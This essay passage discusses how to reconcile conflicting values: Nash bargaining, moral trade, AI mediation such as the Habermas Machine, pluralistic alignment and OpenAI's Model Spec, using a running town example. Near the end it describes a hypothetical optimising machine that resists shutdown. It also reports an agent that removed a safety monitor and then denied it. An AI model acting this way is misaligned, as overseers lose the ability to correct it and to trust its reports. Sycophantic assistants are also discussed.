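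The medium package wins only if the groups must choose a single package without a lottery. Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery, and a coin toss between long and short hours would give average gains of 3 and 3.5. That is slightly better for the residents and no worse for the owners, though a town might still refuse to decide its winter rules by chance.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a charity promises to pay for the residents' deliveries if there is no deal, which makes failure 2 points better for them. Their gains from the three packages fall to −1, 1 and 4. They would now reject long hours, and the products for the other two packages are 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 4 = 4, so Nash's rule selects short hours. The residents get a better deal because they have less to lose by walking away, even though neither the packages nor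 anyone's need for them has changed.

Conversely, if the owners could convincingly threaten to make failure 3 points worse for the residents, the residents' gains would rise to 4, 6 and 9. The products would be 20, 18 and 9, so the owners would get their long hours. Gustav needs protection because he is old and ill and can't easily wait, and the same things weaken his bargaining position. A designer could start the bargaining from a fair fallback instead of the real one, but people would then have to agree on what was fair. They would also have to agree on who the parties were, because the rule counts twenty owners and two thousand residents as one party each.

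### Trades between moral views

Bargaining works best when the parties care most about different things. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the world is better for it, although neither has changed the other's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade.

Forethought doubts that people's values will converge but is more hopeful about trade, because a small group can get most of what it wants through trade if others don't much mind. Suppose most people want a greatly improved version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. People with different aims can sometimes use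 the same resources. A hedonist and someone who mainly values wisdom could agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Very capable AI could help by finding trades nobody had noticed and making contracts nobody could break.

The dispute over drinks allows some trades of this kind. Ines, who campaigns against sugar, may care most about children's teeth, and Emil about what he is allowed to buy. She could drop her demand for a tax if he supported removing cola from primary schools. Hana and Gustav have less to exchange, because both care about the same bar on the same evenings. Forethought notes a similar difficulty with two people who value worship but honour different gods. Each may have more to trade with an environmentalist than with the other. The negotiators in Hana's town could make progress because they added deliveries and air filters to an argument about opening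 hours.

Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her. Forethought considers this a major danger and is not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. Concentrated power is another danger, because if nobody powerful holds a view, its supporters have nothing to trade. Animals and future people can't bargain at all, so they gain only if somebody with resources uses them for their benefit.

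### Machines as mediators

The owners and residents chose from a list that somebody else had drawn up. A mediator can add options to the list. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early test of whether a machine could mediate in small groups. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

1. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question.
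2. A language model drafted many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft.
4. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated vote, and showed the group the winner.
5. Members criticised it, and the system wrote new versions for them to judge.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, and they preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's about 56 per cent of the time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the statements also took account of dissenters instead of just repeating the majority's view. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that when the researchers tried the system in a citizens' assembly, the members' own opinions moved towards a common position.

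A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But the machine could serve thousands of groups at once, and newer language models would probably write better statements. Even with better statements, the main limitation is that people can endorse a statement without settling what to do. Hana and Gustav might both sign "the town should protect vulnerable people and close businesses only when necessary" without agreeing on whether to close the bar on Friday. A system that searches for the widest endorsement may even favour such vague wording.

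A more useful statement might record exactly where the group disagrees. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator could report which points a group agrees on and leave the remaining dispute to a vote or a negotiation. For example, Hana and Gustav might agree on better ventilation, on compensation for lost takings and on how many infections to expect, and disagree only about how much risk is acceptable. That would be progress, even though the machine had not found a policy they both wanted.

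Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with letting people reason together freely. Habermas did not hold that discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting method each build in a view of what discussion is for. The machine still maximises predicted endorsement, a measure its designers chose.

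*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a system which claims to find common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion, so that they can avoid the statements they most dislike. One way to do this is to give each part of the group a veto in proportion to its size when the statements are voted on, so that a fifth of the members could block roughly the fifth of the statements they liked least. How well this protects them would depend on the drafts. If the machine wrote eight versions of the majority's opinion and two compromises, a minority of that size could block only about two of the eight. The drafts must therefore be produced fairly for the vote to be fair, because a language model can write practically any number of them.

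Discussion also takes time, however quickly a machine writes. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it proposes AI representatives that would deliberate on their behalf. This could include people who don't have time to deliberate themselves. But the evidence on losing a vote suggests that people may accept a decision more readily when they have taken part in making it, and someone represented by an AI has hardly done so.

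### Leaving the choice to individuals or communities

Many disputes don't need a common answer. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different values. Laws, courts, customs and habits of compromise stitch them together, and can keep doing so even if the communities never agree. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask an older question, "How can we live together?", instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

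Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for AI systems. A system should know a lot about the setting it works in. Communities should be able to shape its rules, within limits set by the wider society. It should keep adjusting to people's approval and disapproval. Several overlapping bodies should share authority over it, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators. In one of their examples, a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support for a company. A single system that had to suit every setting would need to be bland enough for the least tolerant one, however capable it was.

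This approach suits drinks well. An AI shopping assistant could order cola for Emil and leave it out of his neighbour's basket at the neighbour's request. In the grocery experiment, a third of the customers wanted to restrict their own later choices, and such an assistant would help them without limiting anyone else. *Positive Alignment* also distinguishes guidance that users authorise from goals that others set for them. A school or a sports club could ban sugary drinks on its own premises. The state would still have a reason to tax drinks, at perhaps 0.8 cents an ounce, for the medical bills that fall on other people, but it could leave the rest to drinkers. The arrangement does little for people who need help but never ask for it, or for children whose parents choose for them.

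Contagion is different because one community's choice changes what its neighbours can have. Suppose two towns each have 100 infected people. In the strict town, each infection leads to 0.8 more, so the outbreak shrinks. In the open town, each infection leads to 1.4 more there and another 0.1 in the strict town, through people who commute. The strict town's next round of infections is then:

0.8 × its own infections + 0.1 × the open town's infections

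If we ignore immunity, the strict town would have about 11 new infections in the tenth round on its own. Connected to its neighbour, it has about 490, and from then on its outbreak grows almost as fast as the open town's. Its residents live under strict rules but get little of the benefit. They could close the road, but that would restrict the movement of the open town's residents, who never agreed to it.

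Leibo and colleagues know that communities' rules affect outsiders. Their examples include a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for laws binding on everyone. They rely on courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage such conflicts. That is reasonable, but for contagion it means that a shared body again has to decide how strict the rules should be. Communities can still decide some parts of the policy for themselves, such as whether a church holds its services outdoors.

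The paper is less convincing on questions of fact. It proposes not assuming that people will converge, even on these questions, because communities also have different standards for accepting something as fact. It does accept that better information can settle some disagreements, and the towns badly need that exception in a pandemic. They can live together with different ideas of a good evening out, but if one of them wrongly believes that the virus does not spread indoors, both will suffer.

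People also disagree within smaller communities. If Emil's town bans cola, he may find the town council as overbearing as an optimising machine, although it would be easier to move away from. Whether local choice protects him depends on the limits the wider society sets, and Ines and Emil would disagree about those too.

### Models that represent many views

A single AI system used by millions of people could also be designed to reflect their differences. Researchers call this goal pluralistic alignment, and in 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways for a language model to meet it. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society treats as acceptable, gives the range of reasonable answers. Asked about the drinks tax, it would give the case for protecting health, the case for leaving people alone and the dispute about the burden on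 poor households. A steerable model adopts an outlook on request, so a libertarian can ask for a libertarian's assessment. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If 60 per cent of Germans favoured a tax, about 60 per cent of the answers from a model matched to Germans would favour one.

These methods are useful for advice and research but don't tell a machine how to act. An Overton-pluralistic model would give the town a good briefing but wouldn't decide whether to close the bar. Somebody would also have to decide which answers were reasonable enough to include. If the town put a distributional model in charge and 60 per cent of residents wanted the bar closed, the model might close it on six random evenings out of ten. Hana would lose most of her income, and Gustav would still face the virus on the other four evenings.

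Even as an adviser, a model can represent many views across all its answers and still show each person only one. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that training on people's approval makes assistants inclined to agree with whoever is talking to them. Emil would hear that the tax is an insult to free adults, and Ines would hear that it is overdue. The answers look balanced together, but neither person has heard a good argument from the other side. The paper says a model should admit the limits of its own view, point out conflicts between values, and change its position when given a reason rather than when the user insists. A small test on two models from 2024 and 2025 found that they tended to follow the user's opinion and seldom revised their answers on good grounds. Newer models may behave differently, but checking only whether their answers cover enough opinions would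 not detect the problem.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role instead of the preferences of all humanity, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. People already treat human professions this way. Patients with very different religions can agree that a doctor should tell the truth and keep secrets. Emil and Ines could probably agree that a shopping assistant should not take money from bottlers to recommend cola, and Hana and Gustav could agree that a system advising the health minister should report deaths and lost income separately instead of combining them into a single score that hides how it weighted them.

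Such agreements are easiest to reach for narrow roles. If the role were deciding when to close bars, the whole dispute would return, because both sides would accept the standard "protect public health without needless restrictions" but apply it differently. Systems that each behave properly can also do harm together, or serve an organisation with bad goals.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, take up that last difficulty. A person's wish for friendship becomes "engagement" in a recommendation system, then "daily active users" for the company and finally revenue for its investors. The researchers want AI systems and institutions to work with richer descriptions of what people value, including their reasons. A list of preferences records that one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, but it leaves out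 the arguments about truth, democracy and dignity that the groups could use to persuade each other or find a compromise.

Information about people's reasons would help a bargaining machine too. If it is told only that Hana wants the bar open, she and Gustav seem to be in direct conflict. If it is also told that she needs the income and cares little about the late evenings, it can suggest compensation. Someone who objects to the order itself would need a different offer. Edelman and colleagues list negotiation among the uses they hope for, but they describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

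### Who gets a say in the design

A machine can produce varied answers even when the people it affects have no influence over it. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this variety "outcome pluralism" and contrasts it with "procedural pluralism", in which people can influence or challenge the categories a system uses, the evidence it counts, the way it combines opinions and its later revisions.

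One of Mushkani's cases is a project to make AI-generated pictures of public spaces more inclusive. Over two years, people from 30 community organisations suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers used majority votes to turn these judgements into a training signal, and the project worked in the sense that people preferred the resulting model's images to those of the original. But participants often judged two images equal, and a method that requires a winner from each pair has no good way to use that answer. A tie might mean that the images were equally good, that the pictures didn't show enough to judge, or that "safe" meant different things to a parent and to a teenager whom the police often stop.

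The same could happen with a machine that consulted the public about a pandemic. In the survey of German adults, respondents could choose between levels of restriction and kinds of exemption, but they couldn't object to the list. If someone wanted the government to spend the money on ventilation instead, the results would not have shown it.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes more broadly that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. In predictive policing, for example, software learns from past arrests, and the communities it affects most have the least chance to correct it. LaCroix thinks better design cannot settle such conflicts permanently. Institutions therefore have to keep managing them and give affected people a way to contest decisions.

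This criticism is right about surveys, which treat people as sources of data. But giving people power over the design is hard. If everyone affected can reopen every category, a system may never be ready for use, and if each person can veto a change, the problem of the lone objector returns. A workable version would probably give people a right to be given reasons and to appeal on most questions, and a vote on a few important ones. Those votes would still be subject to the impossibility theorems.

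### A rulebook instead of a mandate

Companies that build AI have to make some of these choices now. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

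OpenAI sets the outer limits on its model's behaviour, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. This arrangement differs from an optimising machine because the model does not add up everyone's welfare and act on the total.

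The Spec also warns against a model that makes up its own mind about people's true wishes or society's future, because the model's judgement would then replace theirs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Yudkowsky's machine would do almost exactly that by following Fred's extrapolated wishes instead of his present ones.

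| Situation | Machine told to maximise collective welfare | Model that follows the Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Emil orders cola | Sends a diet drink if that raises the total | Orders the cola, and may mention a goal he has told it about |
| It finds a better policy than the town's | Carries it out if it can | Explains it to whoever asked |
| Its operators want to shut it down | Resists if it expects the replacement to do worse | Accepts the shutdown |

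A model of this kind can serve people with opposite values because it doesn't have to choose between them. It can help Hana write a petition to open the bar and help Gustav write one to close it. The town still has to decide between the petitions. The Spec avoids much of the optimising machine's difficulty by leaving the hardest part to existing politics, which is flawed.

It doesn't avoid the difficulty entirely. Minimising harm sometimes means weighing a user's wishes against other people's interests, and Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The limits also come from a company rather than from the people who live with them. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but consulting people doesn't give them the power to revise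 that Mushkani has in mind. The Spec also describes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company admits that they do not yet fully reflect it. Constantin reports that a week before publishing the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly could work for an optimiser. A health ministry might ask it to find the lockdown with the highest welfare score, using the ministry's own figure for the value of a life. The model could point out that the answer depends heavily on that figure and show the results for other figures. But if the ministry insisted, and the request broke none of OpenAI's limits, the model would do the calculation, and Hana and Gustav would have to take their objections to the ministry.
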